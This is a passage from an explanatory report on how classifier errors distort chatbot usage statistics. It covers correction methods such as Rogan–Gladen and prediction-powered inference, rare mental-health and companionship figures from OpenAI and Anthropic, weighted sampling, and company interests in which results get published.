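Suppose the work classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 (illustrative values). The prevalence behind the 27% would then be:

(0.27 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.22 / 0.85 ≈ 25.9%

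The reported share is only 1.1 points too high because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel. The classifier wrongly adds messages worth 3.7 points and misses work messages worth 2.6. With a different specificity, the same 27% can mean something quite different:

| Specificity (sensitivity 0.90) | Prevalence behind a reported 27% |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 30.0% |
| 0.99 | 29.2% |
| 0.97 | 27.6% |
| 0.95 | 25.9% |
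| 0.90 | 21.3% |
| 0.85 | 16.0% |

Specificity matters more than sensitivity because about three-quarters of the messages are not about work. If sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.95, lowering specificity by one percentage point changes the corrected share by 0.9 points, while lowering sensitivity by the same amount changes it by 0.3 points.

With these error rates, the classifier's mistakes cancel out when a third of messages are about work. The reported share is too high when the true share is lower than that, and too low when it is higher. OpenAI's 32.2% for September 2026 would be almost exactly right, while its 51.6% for July 2024 would be 3.2 points too low.

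Sampling error is much smaller than classifier error. For a reported share of 2%, a simple random sample of 100,000 messages has a 95% margin of error of about 0.09 percentage points. If the classifier had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the true share would be about 1.1%. The reported share would then be too high by about 0.9 percentage points, ten times the margin of error.

Correcting a reported share requires both the classifier's sensitivity and its specificity, because the same Cohen's kappa can fit different true shares. For example, a classifier might report a share of 27% and have a kappa of 0.83, the value reported for OpenAI's work classifier. If all its errors were false positives, the true share would be about 21%. If they were all false negatives, it would be about 34%.

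Some validation studies show how many of a classifier's labels were right but not how many examples it missed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined how often users accept, check or challenge a chatbot's answers, and had this limitation because a person reviewed only 100 examples of each label from each of two public chat collections. Suppose a classifier puts 1,000 of 10,000 messages in a category and 900 of those labels are right. If 1% of the other 9,000 messages also belong in the category, its true share is 9.9%, but if 10% do, its true share is 18%. A validation set therefore also needs messages that the classifier left out of the category.

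### More than two categories

When a classifier chooses between several categories, every message it wrongly takes out of one goes into another. A confusion matrix shows, for each true category, which labels the classifier gives. In this invented example, each row adds up to 100%:

| True category | Labelled work | Labelled coursework | Labelled personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 90% | 2% | 8% |
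| Coursework | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| Personal | 10% | 5% | 85% |

If 25% of messages are work, 20% coursework and 55% personal, the reported work share is:

0.90 × 25% + 0.05 × 20% + 0.10 × 55% = 29%

The same calculation gives 20.25% for coursework and 50.75% for personal messages. To correct the shares, researchers write one such equation for each category and solve them together for the true shares.

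The matrix also shows why the classifier's specificity for work may change with the mix of non-work messages. Suppose exams begin, coursework doubles to 40% of messages, personal messages fall to 35% and work stays at 25%. The reported work share falls from 29% to 28%, because this classifier mislabels a smaller fraction of coursework than of personal messages as work.

Long lists of categories need many more human labels because they allow more kinds of mistake. OpenAI's 24 detailed topics allow 552 (24 × 23), and even the seven published topics allow 42.

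### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers can also correct a share without estimating sensitivity and specificity. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), people label a small random sample of the messages, and the researchers measure how far off the classifier's total is in that sample. They then subtract this difference from the classifier's share of the full data:

PPI estimate = classifier's share of all messages − (classifier's share of the sample − people's share of the sample)

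Suppose a classifier labels 27% of a million messages as work. In a random sample of 1,000 of them, it labels 28% as work, while people label 26.5% as work. The classifier's share is 1.5 points too high in the sample, so subtracting 1.5 points from 27% gives a corrected estimate of 25.5% for all the messages.

A refined version, PPI++, weights the classifier's labels according to how well they predict the human labels. If the classifier's labels are nearly useless, the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

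Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples Rogan–Gladen is less precise than PPI unless the classifier is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight is at least as precise as either. The table uses their variance formulas to calculate 95% margins of error for a prevalence of 25.9%, with 1,000 human labels and a million machine labels:

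| Method | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 | Sensitivity and specificity 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.8 points | 15.2 points |
| PPI | 1.6 points | 3.7 points |
| PPI++ | 1.5 points | 2.7 points |

The choice of method makes little difference with the good classifier, but with the weak one, Rogan–Gladen is almost useless and plain PPI is less precise than an estimate that ignores the classifier.

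Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on people's votes between answers from two chatbots. They used only 10% of the votes, fewer than 50 for each pair of chatbots, and had language models judge the rest. The 90% confidence intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. Without correction, the intervals were narrow, but for three of the six combinations of judge and chatbots they never contained the true value.

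PPI is more precise, but its human-labelled sample has to represent the messages being counted. Rogan–Gladen can use a sample with a different share of work messages, as long as the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. Suppose half of the messages in a public collection are about work, and the classifier's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.95 everywhere. It would label 47.5% of that collection as work, 2.5 points too few. Someone who used the collection for PPI would add 2.5 points to the classifier's 27% and get 29.5%, whereas Rogan–Gladen would give the true prevalence of 25.9%.

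OpenAI can't apply prediction-powered inference (PPI) to its private chats because PPI needs a random sample of labelled private messages, and OpenAI's human labels come from WildChat. Reweighting doesn't avoid the problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI++ with labels from another population becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator once its weight is set to remove the bias.

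When human labels are scarce, researchers can also limit the error rates to plausible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the prevalence and the error rates together, but allows only error rates within a range calculated from the human labels. In the paper's tests, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Estimating separate error rates for messages that the model was more and less confident about reduced it by up to about 30%. If the allowed range is wrong, however, the estimate can be biased, and adding machine labels won't remove the bias.

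### Trends and differences between groups

If a classifier's error rates stay the same, they make a trend look smaller:

change in reported share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × change in prevalence

Statisticians call the factor in brackets Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the true category. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, J is 0.85, so the 19.4-point fall in ChatGPT's reported work share would mean a true fall of 22.8 points.

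If the error rates change, they can create a trend or reverse one. Sensitivity is 0.90 throughout these examples:

| Prevalence | Specificity | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 50% to 30% | 0.95 throughout | Falls from 47.5% to 30.5% |
| Stays at 30% | Falls from 0.95 to 0.90 | Rises from 30.5% to 34.0% |
| Rises from 30% to 33% | Rises from 0.90 to 0.95 | Falls from 34.0% to 33.1% |

Specificity could change because the company switches the classifier to a new model, or because people start sending messages that are harder to classify. Recalculating the whole series with one classifier removes only the first cause.

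Classifier errors are unlikely to explain most of the fall in ChatGPT's reported work share. If the true work share had stayed at 35% and sensitivity at 0.90, the classifier would have had to mislabel about 31% of non-work messages as work in July 2024 and only 1% in September 2026. A much smaller shift in this error rate could produce a change of one or two points in the reported share.

Comparisons between countries or age groups have the same problem. If 25.9% of messages are about work in each of two countries, but the classifier's specificity is 0.95 in one and 0.90 in the other, the reported shares will be 27.0% and 30.7%. In their four-country study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the accuracy of the classifier for work, coursework and personal use ranged from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India, though the samples were too small to rule out chance. If older people write more formally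 and the classifier mislabels formal writing as work, their reported work share will be too high.

A good overall score can hide such differences. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compared countries by income and language, using a classifier with English instructions on conversations in many languages. The classifier had a good kappa of 0.743 against the human consensus, but a single kappa can't show whether it was equally accurate in each language.

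*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found a false trend of this kind. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, label 1.25 million comments on news articles as toxic or not, and compared its labels with those of human raters. With each level deeper in a reply thread, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points according to the raters' labels but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's.

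The word "you" was the main cause of the false rise. Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word and 51% of those that used it or a related word at least four times. People address each other more often deep in a thread, so Haiku made more mistakes there. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" in a sample of the comments, about two-thirds of the false rise disappeared.

Yue and Vance did not find this bias in dialogues with chatbots, so it may not affect usage statistics. But a classifier could create a false trend in the same way whenever its mistakes are more common in some months or groups than in others. They also proved that high agreement doesn't rule this out. On the same comments, a classifier with a kappa of 0.9 could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

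### When correction makes a figure worse

When Yue and Vance corrected Haiku's labels using a single sensitivity and specificity for all comments, the false rise more than doubled, to 2.02 points per level. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides the whole trend by J, which also enlarges any part of the trend caused by error rates that differ by depth. Measuring the error rates separately at each depth would avoid this, but it requires many more human labels.

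Fiedler ran into a similar problem when comparing two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions. Another model judged whether each answer was right. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's labels put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

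The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (a J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38), so shared error rates were wrong for both. With separate human labels for each model, PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the real difference. A company could make the same mistake of sharing error rates if it used those from one group of users to correct another group's figures.

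A low J also magnifies small errors in the validation data. For a rare category, an error in the measured specificity produces an error roughly 1/J times as large in the corrected prevalence. At a J of 0.85 this adds little, but at 0.2 it multiplies the error by five. The Rogan–Gladen correction can even give a negative prevalence. This happens if the reported share is 27% and the measured specificity is 0.70, because false positives alone should produce a share of 30% even if no message were about work. At least some of the data must then be unrepresentative or affected by chance.

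Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group, with a confidence interval, before correcting a comparison. If J clearly differs between groups, each group should be corrected with its own error rates. Similar values support using the same rates for every group but don't prove that doing so is safe, because one group could have higher sensitivity and another higher specificity.

Validating a classifier separately for every group would take many human labels. With the good classifier in the earlier example, PPI needs about 2,400 labels for a margin of error of one percentage point. Doing this for each of 100 countries would take about 240,000 labels, and tracking changes over time would take more. Researchers can reduce the number by having people label the messages that affect a comparison most. Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, does this and records each comment's chance of selection to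 keep the trend estimate unbiased. In their data, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise.

### When people disagree about the labels

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If two labellers follow different rules, the corrected share depends on whose labels the researchers use. Suppose 4% of messages are about job applications, and one labeller counts them as work while another doesn't. Even a perfect correction would produce work shares 4 percentage points apart.

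Human labellers can disagree with each other almost as much as the classifier disagrees with them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a language model applied 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviour to about 391,000 messages. On a sample of 560, its kappa with the human labels was 0.566, while a similar measure of agreement among the human labellers was 0.613. The model did almost as well as could be expected, but the people who defined the codes disagreed too often for anyone to say exactly how common each behaviour was.

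Researchers can reduce the problem by settling disagreements before they test the classifier. For *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), two research assistants classified 1,600 chatbot sessions by the user's intent and discussed the cases where they differed, and a third person decided if necessary. The two assistants' kappa was 0.842, and the classifier matched the final labels in 83.9% of sessions. Most mismatches involved opening messages that were short or ambiguous, or that contained several requests. Settling such cases gives researchers one consistent set of labels, but another team might have settled them differently.

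The number of raters per comment can change a result. In Yue and Vance's data, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as other replies when each label was the majority view of all the raters, but only 1.63 times as likely when each label came from one randomly chosen rater. Random mistakes by single raters shrink the measured ratio, just as constant classifier error rates shrink a trend.

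### When models disagree

Researchers without human labels can still check how much their result depends on the choice of model. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models how far generative AI could help with 1,100 combinations of tasks and occupations. They used the ratings to give each British job an exposure score between 0 and 1. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

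The models agreed much better on which jobs were more exposed, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. Running the same model again hardly changed the ranking, but switching between versions of Google's models changed it about as much as switching between companies. Repeating a classification with one model can therefore make the labels look more reliable than they are.

Henseke and colleagues therefore ran each analysis nine times, once with each model's ratings, and reported the full range of results. They also combined the results using a formula that Donald Rubin developed for missing data:

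total variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/number of models) × variance between the models' results

The effect of the models' disagreement depended on the question. After 2022, pay fell by about 2% in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. The result was similar with all nine models, and their disagreement accounted for only about 5% of the total variance. For new job adverts, after adjusting for how easily people could do each job from home, seven models gave a clear increase in more exposed occupations and two gave a slight decrease. Disagreement accounted for 98% of the variance, so a study using only one model could have reported either a clear increase or no effect.

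The same method would work for a usage statistic. Suppose three classifiers label the same million messages, giving work shares of 27%, 30% and 33%. The standard error from sampling alone is about 0.05 points, but it rises to about 3.5 points when the disagreement between classifiers is included. A company that published only one of the three figures, with its sampling margin, would greatly overstate the certainty of the estimate.

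Models can agree and still be wrong. If all three misclassify formal personal letters as work, their average estimate of the work share will be too high, and the combined standard error won't reflect the bias. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a bias that all the models share. They also chose the nine models themselves, so other models' estimates may fall outside the range.

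### What published usage reports do

Published usage reports rarely, if ever, correct their shares for classifier errors. OpenAI's documentation for the first Signals release doesn't describe a correction for mislabelled messages, and OpenAI's October 2026 page doesn't mention one.

OpenAI could apply the Rogan–Gladen correction using its WildChat test, but the result would be imprecise. If the test's 149 labelled conversations had a similar share of work messages and the classifier had the error rates from the first example, the corrected figure for June 2025 would be 25.9%, give or take 4.6 points. That margin holds only if the classifier makes mistakes equally often on WildChat and on private messages.

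Roy Chowdhury and Garimella went further by changing how they interpreted a result. After finding that only 35% of the classifier's Expressing labels were right, they treated its share for that category as an upper bound. They could also have estimated the prevalence from their validation figures. Since the classifier found 78% of the conversations that truly belonged there, the calculation is:

prevalence = reported share × 0.35 / 0.78 ≈ 0.45 × reported share

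The true share would then be less than half the reported one. This estimate is rough because the validation set had just 194 conversations, few of them in that category.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reused classifier instructions from earlier research on ChatGPT without retesting them, on the grounds that the earlier researchers had already validated them. The study analyses WildChat, where OpenAI tested its classifiers, so relying on those test results is more reasonable than it would be for private messages. But the error rate can still differ from the one OpenAI measured, because a different model can follow the same instructions differently, and Australian users may write about different things from the people in OpenAI's test.

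Readers could make some of these corrections themselves if companies published each classifier's confusion matrix, the number of human labels, and the source of the test messages. A kappa or an overall accuracy figure isn't enough to do this.

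## Counting rare and sensitive conversations

Conversations about suicide or delusions are a tiny fraction of chatbot traffic. Because they are so rare, a classifier that wrongly flags one ordinary message in a thousand can produce almost as many false positives as true positives.

Suppose that 0.15% of messages belong to a category, or 1,500 in every million, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80. It finds 1,200 of them whatever its specificity, but the number of false flags varies enormously:

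| Specificity | False flags per million messages | Reported share | Fraction of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | about 100 | 0.13% | 8% |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 0.22% | 45% |
| 99.5% | about 5,000 | 0.62% | 81% |
| 99% | about 10,000 | 1.12% | 89% |

A specificity of 99.5% would be excellent for a common category such as work. Here it makes the reported share four times too high.

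Missed messages do less damage. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. For rare categories, their formula for the error, as a fraction of the true share, is approximately:

relative error ≈ (1 − specificity) / prevalence − (1 − sensitivity)

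A classifier that misses a fifth of the real cases lowers the reported share by a fifth, however rare the category is. But at a fixed specificity, the relative error from false positives grows without limit as the category gets rarer.

Researchers need thousands of ordinary messages to measure such a high specificity. If people check the classifier's labels on 3,000 of them and find no errors, researchers can be 95% confident that it wrongly flags at most about 0.1% of ordinary messages (3 divided by 3,000). With only 149 conversations, the size of OpenAI's test for the 2025 study, a perfect result would still allow an error rate of about 2%, so a study could report a 2% share for a topic that nobody discusses.

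If specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, the reported share in the example would rise from 0.22% to 0.32%. Pinterest therefore treats sudden rises as suspect. Its staff label the same items again, and experts check those that affect the estimate most.

### OpenAI's mental health figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October of that year, estimates how often users show signs of three problems:

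| Problem | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures have different definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* mistakenly describes both as measuring the same indicators.

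For emotional attachment, OpenAI tries to separate healthy use from concerning use, such as when someone seems attached only to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. A person who enjoys chatting with ChatGPT in the evening shouldn't count as concerning.

Some users show signs of more than one problem, so adding the three user shares would count them more than once. The share showing signs of at least one problem is between 0.15%, if the groups overlap completely, and 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all.

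OpenAI calls these initial estimates and says they may change substantially. It warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect such low figures, and that it must accept some false positives to find a useful fraction of real cases. It also says later measurements may not be comparable because its definitions and tools keep changing.

More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. OpenAI reports that they agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's answers were desirable. Its post gives no figures for how often clinicians agree that a user has signs of psychosis, or how often the classifier's labels match their judgments.

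The low shares imply that specificity is high. If 0.01% is the uncorrected share of messages that OpenAI's system flagged for psychosis or mania, the system wrongly flagged at most about one ordinary message in 10,000. That is a low error rate, but even if the system wrongly flagged only one in 20,000, about half of its flags would be wrong.

False positives can matter even more in the user figures, because each message is another chance for a mistake. In mid-2025, ChatGPT's weekly users sent an average of about 25 messages a week. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, a system that wrongly flagged three in every 100,000 messages at random would flag about 0.075% of users, slightly more than OpenAI's whole figure for psychosis and mania.

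Random errors alone probably don't explain that figure. The published shares imply two to six flagged messages for each flagged user, whereas random errors would rarely hit the same user twice in a week. But errors can also cluster in one user's messages. Someone writing a novel with a paranoid narrator could send dozens of messages that look like signs of psychosis.

These problems are too rare to measure well with Signals. In a monthly sample of a million messages, 0.01% is only 100 messages, and OpenAI withholds cells that small.

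### From a share to a number of people

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said earlier in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central. Of those, 0.15% is 1.2 million users a week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI's post doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity behind this estimate. If the 0.15% is an uncorrected reported share, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives these numbers for different error rates, measured per user:

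| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 million | 2.4 million |
| 99.95% | 1.0 million | 1.6 million |
| 99.9% | 0.5 million | 0.8 million |

A fair summary would be "about 1.2 million users, but possibly from half a million to 2.4 million", and error rates outside the table would widen that range. Other sources of uncertainty are small by comparison. Because of rounding to 0.15%, the estimate could be off by 40,000 users in either direction, and a random sample of a million users would add a margin of error of about 60,000.

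These numbers count accounts with certain language in their messages, not people with a diagnosis. Some people at risk never mention it to a chatbot, and some people whose messages are counted may be asking on behalf of a friend. Multiplying the weekly number by 52 also wouldn't give a yearly total, because some people will appear in many weeks.

Windows Central converted OpenAI's 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania into about 560,000 users "actively turning to the AI bot for mental health help". The multiplication is right, but OpenAI counted possible signs of illness, not requests for help. Someone who tells ChatGPT that aircraft are stealing their thoughts shows such a sign but may not be asking for mental health help.

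### How common emotional conversations are

Emotional conversations are much more common than signs of a crisis but still make up a small share of use in the companies' data. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) puts them at 2.9% of conversations on Claude Free and Pro.

Anthropic started with 4,459,238 randomly sampled conversations from April 6 to 18, 2025, according to its *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first removed conversations that were mainly for producing content, such as stories and business documents. It then flagged six kinds of emotional conversation: counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic roleplay and sexual roleplay. A conversation could have several labels, and roleplay had to include at least four messages from the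 user. This left 131,484 conversations.

Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%. Anthropic defines companionship as seeking friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or a mutual emotional connection from Claude or a character it plays.

Anthropic revised its definitions in two pilots on WildChat until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. It then tested the final version on 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, for example by submitting feedback. People and Claude agreed 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was for producing content and 84.3% of the time on the type of emotional conversation.

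Those rates don't show whether 2.9% is accurate. If Anthropic's classifier had a sensitivity of 0.80 but wrongly chose an emotional category for 2% of other conversations, the true share would be only about 1.2%. The same rate of false positives would distort the companionship figure even more because that category is smaller.

To check whether its categories missed much, Anthropic also asked Claude whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user. Of the conversations it judged significant, 86% also fell into at least one of the six categories. The rest often involved medical information, dream interpretation or poetry, which Anthropic had left out on purpose. This suggests that the list is fairly complete, but the same model answered both questions, so it could have missed the same conversations twice.

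The study can't show how many people use Claude for companionship. The sample averaged at most 1.15 conversations per user in each category, so a few heavy users didn't produce the results, but a random sample would rarely include many conversations from one person anyway. Anthropic did not analyse whole user histories, so it couldn't study emotional dependency either.

The share for roleplay is also low partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay and prohibits sexually explicit content. Apps built for companionship could have very different figures.

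Rates for ChatGPT are similarly low. Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic notes that research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also found low rates of emotional use of ChatGPT. However, OpenAI found emotional topics more often in voice conversations, and Anthropic's study covered only text.

A small share can still be a large number. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is about 48 million messages.

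In a later Anthropic study of one million Claude conversations, users sought personal advice in about 6% of them, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. That category included health, careers and personal finance, so the figure doesn't show that emotional use doubled. Only 12% of the advice was about relationships, or about 0.7% of all conversations. The article describes the 6% as tens of thousands of people, but it is about 60,000 conversations. Claude's users may have had far more such conversations outside the sample.

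### Why surveys find much more companionship

In 2025, the US nonprofit Common Sense Media called the use of AI companions "mainstream teen behavior", as Fox News reported. Several surveys from 2026 seem to support this:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | About 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | 33% had used AI as a companion |
| Young Life, a Christian youth organisation | Adolescents and young adults in 11 countries | More than a third had an AI companion |
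| Elon University | US adults who use the internet | 27% made significant emotional or social use of AI companions |

The Gallup figures come from Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). The other figures come from Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) and Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

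Gallup's 33% and Anthropic's figure of less than 0.5% can both be right, because Gallup counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. Suppose a third of Claude's users sometimes used it for companionship, and had as many conversations on average as other users. If 1.5% of their conversations were for companionship, such conversations would make up 0.5% of the total. Someone who had ten conversations a week would reach that rate with one companionship conversation about every seven weeks.

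Many survey respondents probably also add little to the companies' totals. Gault reports that nearly half of the young people in the United States, Britain and Canada had used AI at most a few times in the past month.

The surveys and the logs also cover different people and products. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures cover adults, while some of Gallup's respondents were 15. A survey can also include companion apps, which don't appear in the logs of ChatGPT or Claude. Age can't explain the whole gap, because Elon University found a high figure among adults.

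"Companion" can also mean something different in a survey answer than in a classifier's labels. Someone who tells a chatbot about an argument with a friend might call the conversation companionship, while Anthropic's classifier might label it interpersonal advice. Most conversations that Anthropic labelled as companionship also had the advice label. OpenAI's 0.15% figure for emotional attachment covers only possible signs of unhealthy attachment, which is much narrower than either a respondent's or Anthropic's definition of companionship.

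Companionship is still not a leading use of general chatbots. Even in Gallup's survey, it came well behind looking up information (82%) and asking for advice (68%). But 33% is the more useful figure for a school or regulator that wants to know how many young people have tried it. Neither kind of data can show how companionship affects them. Gallup found that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but its researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness had led people to AI or AI had made them lonelier.

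### Sampling likely cases more often

Random sampling is an inefficient way to study something rare. At a prevalence of 0.15%, someone who labels 10,000 random messages will find about 15 cases. Researchers can find many more by choosing messages that are likely to belong to the category, but they then have to correct for this selection.

Pinterest does this every day with the posts its users see. As Dobi and colleagues explain, the method has four steps:

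1. An existing safety model gives each post a risk score.
2. A program draws a random sample in which a post's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times its risk score. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest posts some chance.
3. A language model labels the sampled posts, following the written policy. The risk score plays no part in the label.
4. A program weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that a post with a tenth of the chance counts ten times as much.

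The same idea would work for chatbot messages. In this invented example, 1,500 of a million messages are real cases, and a risk score puts 20,000 messages in a high-risk group:

| Group | Messages | Sampled | Real cases in the sample | Each counts as | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20,000 | 2,000 | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Low risk | 980,000 | 9,800 | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,800 | 123 | | 1,500 |

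A simple random sample of 11,800 messages would contain only about 18 real cases. Its margin of error would be about 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.04 for this design. To match that precision, researchers would need to label about 36,000 randomly sampled messages.

The low-risk sample contains only three real cases, but without it the estimate would be 1,200, because it would leave out every real case with a low risk score. These three cases also account for most of the remaining uncertainty. If the sample had happened to contain six, the estimate would have been 1,800.

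At Pinterest, risk scores increased the fraction of rule-breaking posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. In a simulation, they made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. A worse risk score widened the interval by up to 63% but caused almost no bias. When Dobi and colleagues relied too heavily on the scores, by raising them to the fourth power, the interval became almost three times as wide because a few posts with very low chances of selection dominated the estimate.

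Weighted sampling reduces sampling error but doesn't correct wrong labels. In the example, a language model with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about ten of the low-risk messages. Each counts as 100 messages, so they would add about 1,000 false cases to the estimate.

However, the sample would produce few enough flags for people to check. If the model's sensitivity were 0.80, it would flag about 110 of the 11,800 sampled messages, compared with about 2,200 if it labelled all one million. Pinterest can ask an expert to look at a doubtful post, but a chatbot company can do this only with conversations that its staff are allowed to read.

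Pinterest normally publishes uncorrected shares on its internal dashboards. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the reported share, using error rates from posts sampled in the same way. For a reported share of 0.15%, that threshold would be 0.015%. To show that a classifier's false positive rate was below it, people would have to check about 20,000 ordinary messages and find no false flags.

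Estimating the share of users would need another step. Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users first and then items from each user's activity, but leave the details to future work.

### When a classifier flags nothing

A reported share of zero may mean that a category is empty, or that the classifier can't detect the conversations that belong in it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automated quality check on a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The check passed all 100 conversations in one set of tests, but a human review of the same conversations found 23 distinct defects.

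The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the missing cases. When the reported share is zero, the numerator is specificity minus 1, so the corrected prevalence is zero or negative.

The underlying language model had often detected the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check reported no failures because the software did not use those notes. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A count of religious questions based on OpenAI's topic labels would also be zero, because none of the labels covers religion.

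Zero flags can limit the possible prevalence if researchers know the classifier's sensitivity. The upper limit, with 95% confidence, is approximately:

highest plausible prevalence ≈ 3 / (number of messages × sensitivity)

If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags none of 10,000 messages, the prevalence is probably below 0.04%. With a sensitivity of 0.05, it could be as high as 0.6%, and with a sensitivity of zero, the result gives no information about prevalence. The ordering chatbot's check had a sensitivity close to zero, but Zhang and colleagues deliberately used difficult test conversations, so it might have caught a larger fraction of the problems in ordinary use.

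Measuring sensitivity for a rare category is hard because human readers miss cases too. Two people independently reviewed 80 of the ordering chatbot's conversations for defects and agreed on 90% of them. But of the 16 conversations in which at least one reader found a defect, both found one in only eight. A classifier tested against just one of these readers could appear to find every case while missing several that only the other reader caught.

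## How company interests can shape what is measured and published

A company can publish accurate figures and still give a misleading picture of how people use its chatbot, because it decides which questions to ask about the logs, how to define the categories, which results to release and how to describe them. OpenAI's publications include questions and descriptions that favour the company, and a former employee has complained about pressure on what its economists publish. There is no public evidence that a company has defined a category to suit its interests.

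### Questions and categories

In August 2026, just before the new school year, OpenAI published *Learning Never Stops*, a report for teachers and students. According to the report, people tested their own knowledge in up to 70 million conversations a week. In the United States, messages about classwork and homework peaked at more than 460 million a week.

The report doesn't give a matching count of requests for finished essays or quick answers. OpenAI acknowledges that its wider homework analysis doesn't yet show how much use is "productive practice versus quick-answer seeking or cognitive offloading" (letting the chatbot do the thinking). A school deciding whether to allow ChatGPT would want to know how common each is. Readers also can't calculate what fraction of schoolwork is self-testing, because one figure counts conversations, apparently worldwide, and the other counts US messages.

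OpenAI also reports that 63% of the self-testing conversations included answer-checking, 58% included the learner's own attempt and 51% included a request for practice. These percentages may mostly reflect how OpenAI selected the conversations. If its classifier used answer-checking and practice to identify self-testing, many of the conversations would contain them by definition. OpenAI calls the percentages internal estimates and doesn't give the classifier's instructions. Signals can't resolve this, because its topic instruction has a label for tutoring but none for homework.

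OpenAI has a commercial interest in how schools see ChatGPT. It posted its announcement of the report, *Learning never stops* (2026), under the heading "Product". Six days later, in its education newsletter, OpenAI (2026) said ChatGPT for Teachers was expanding to 55 more US school systems and offered college students free ChatGPT Plus. Futurism reported that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier put about $23 million into a partnership with the American Federation of Teachers.

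None of this shows why OpenAI counted self-testing and not quick answers. Quick answers may be harder to recognise from the text of a conversation. OpenAI has also started to study ChatGPT's effects on learning directly. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reported in March that the company planned to give schools and universities its measurement tools but had not yet published long-term results.

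OpenAI has not rewritten its classifier's instruction for the work label since the 2025 study, although this label would be an obvious one to adjust because the company earns money from both workplace subscriptions and advertising.

### Who wrote the ChatGPT study

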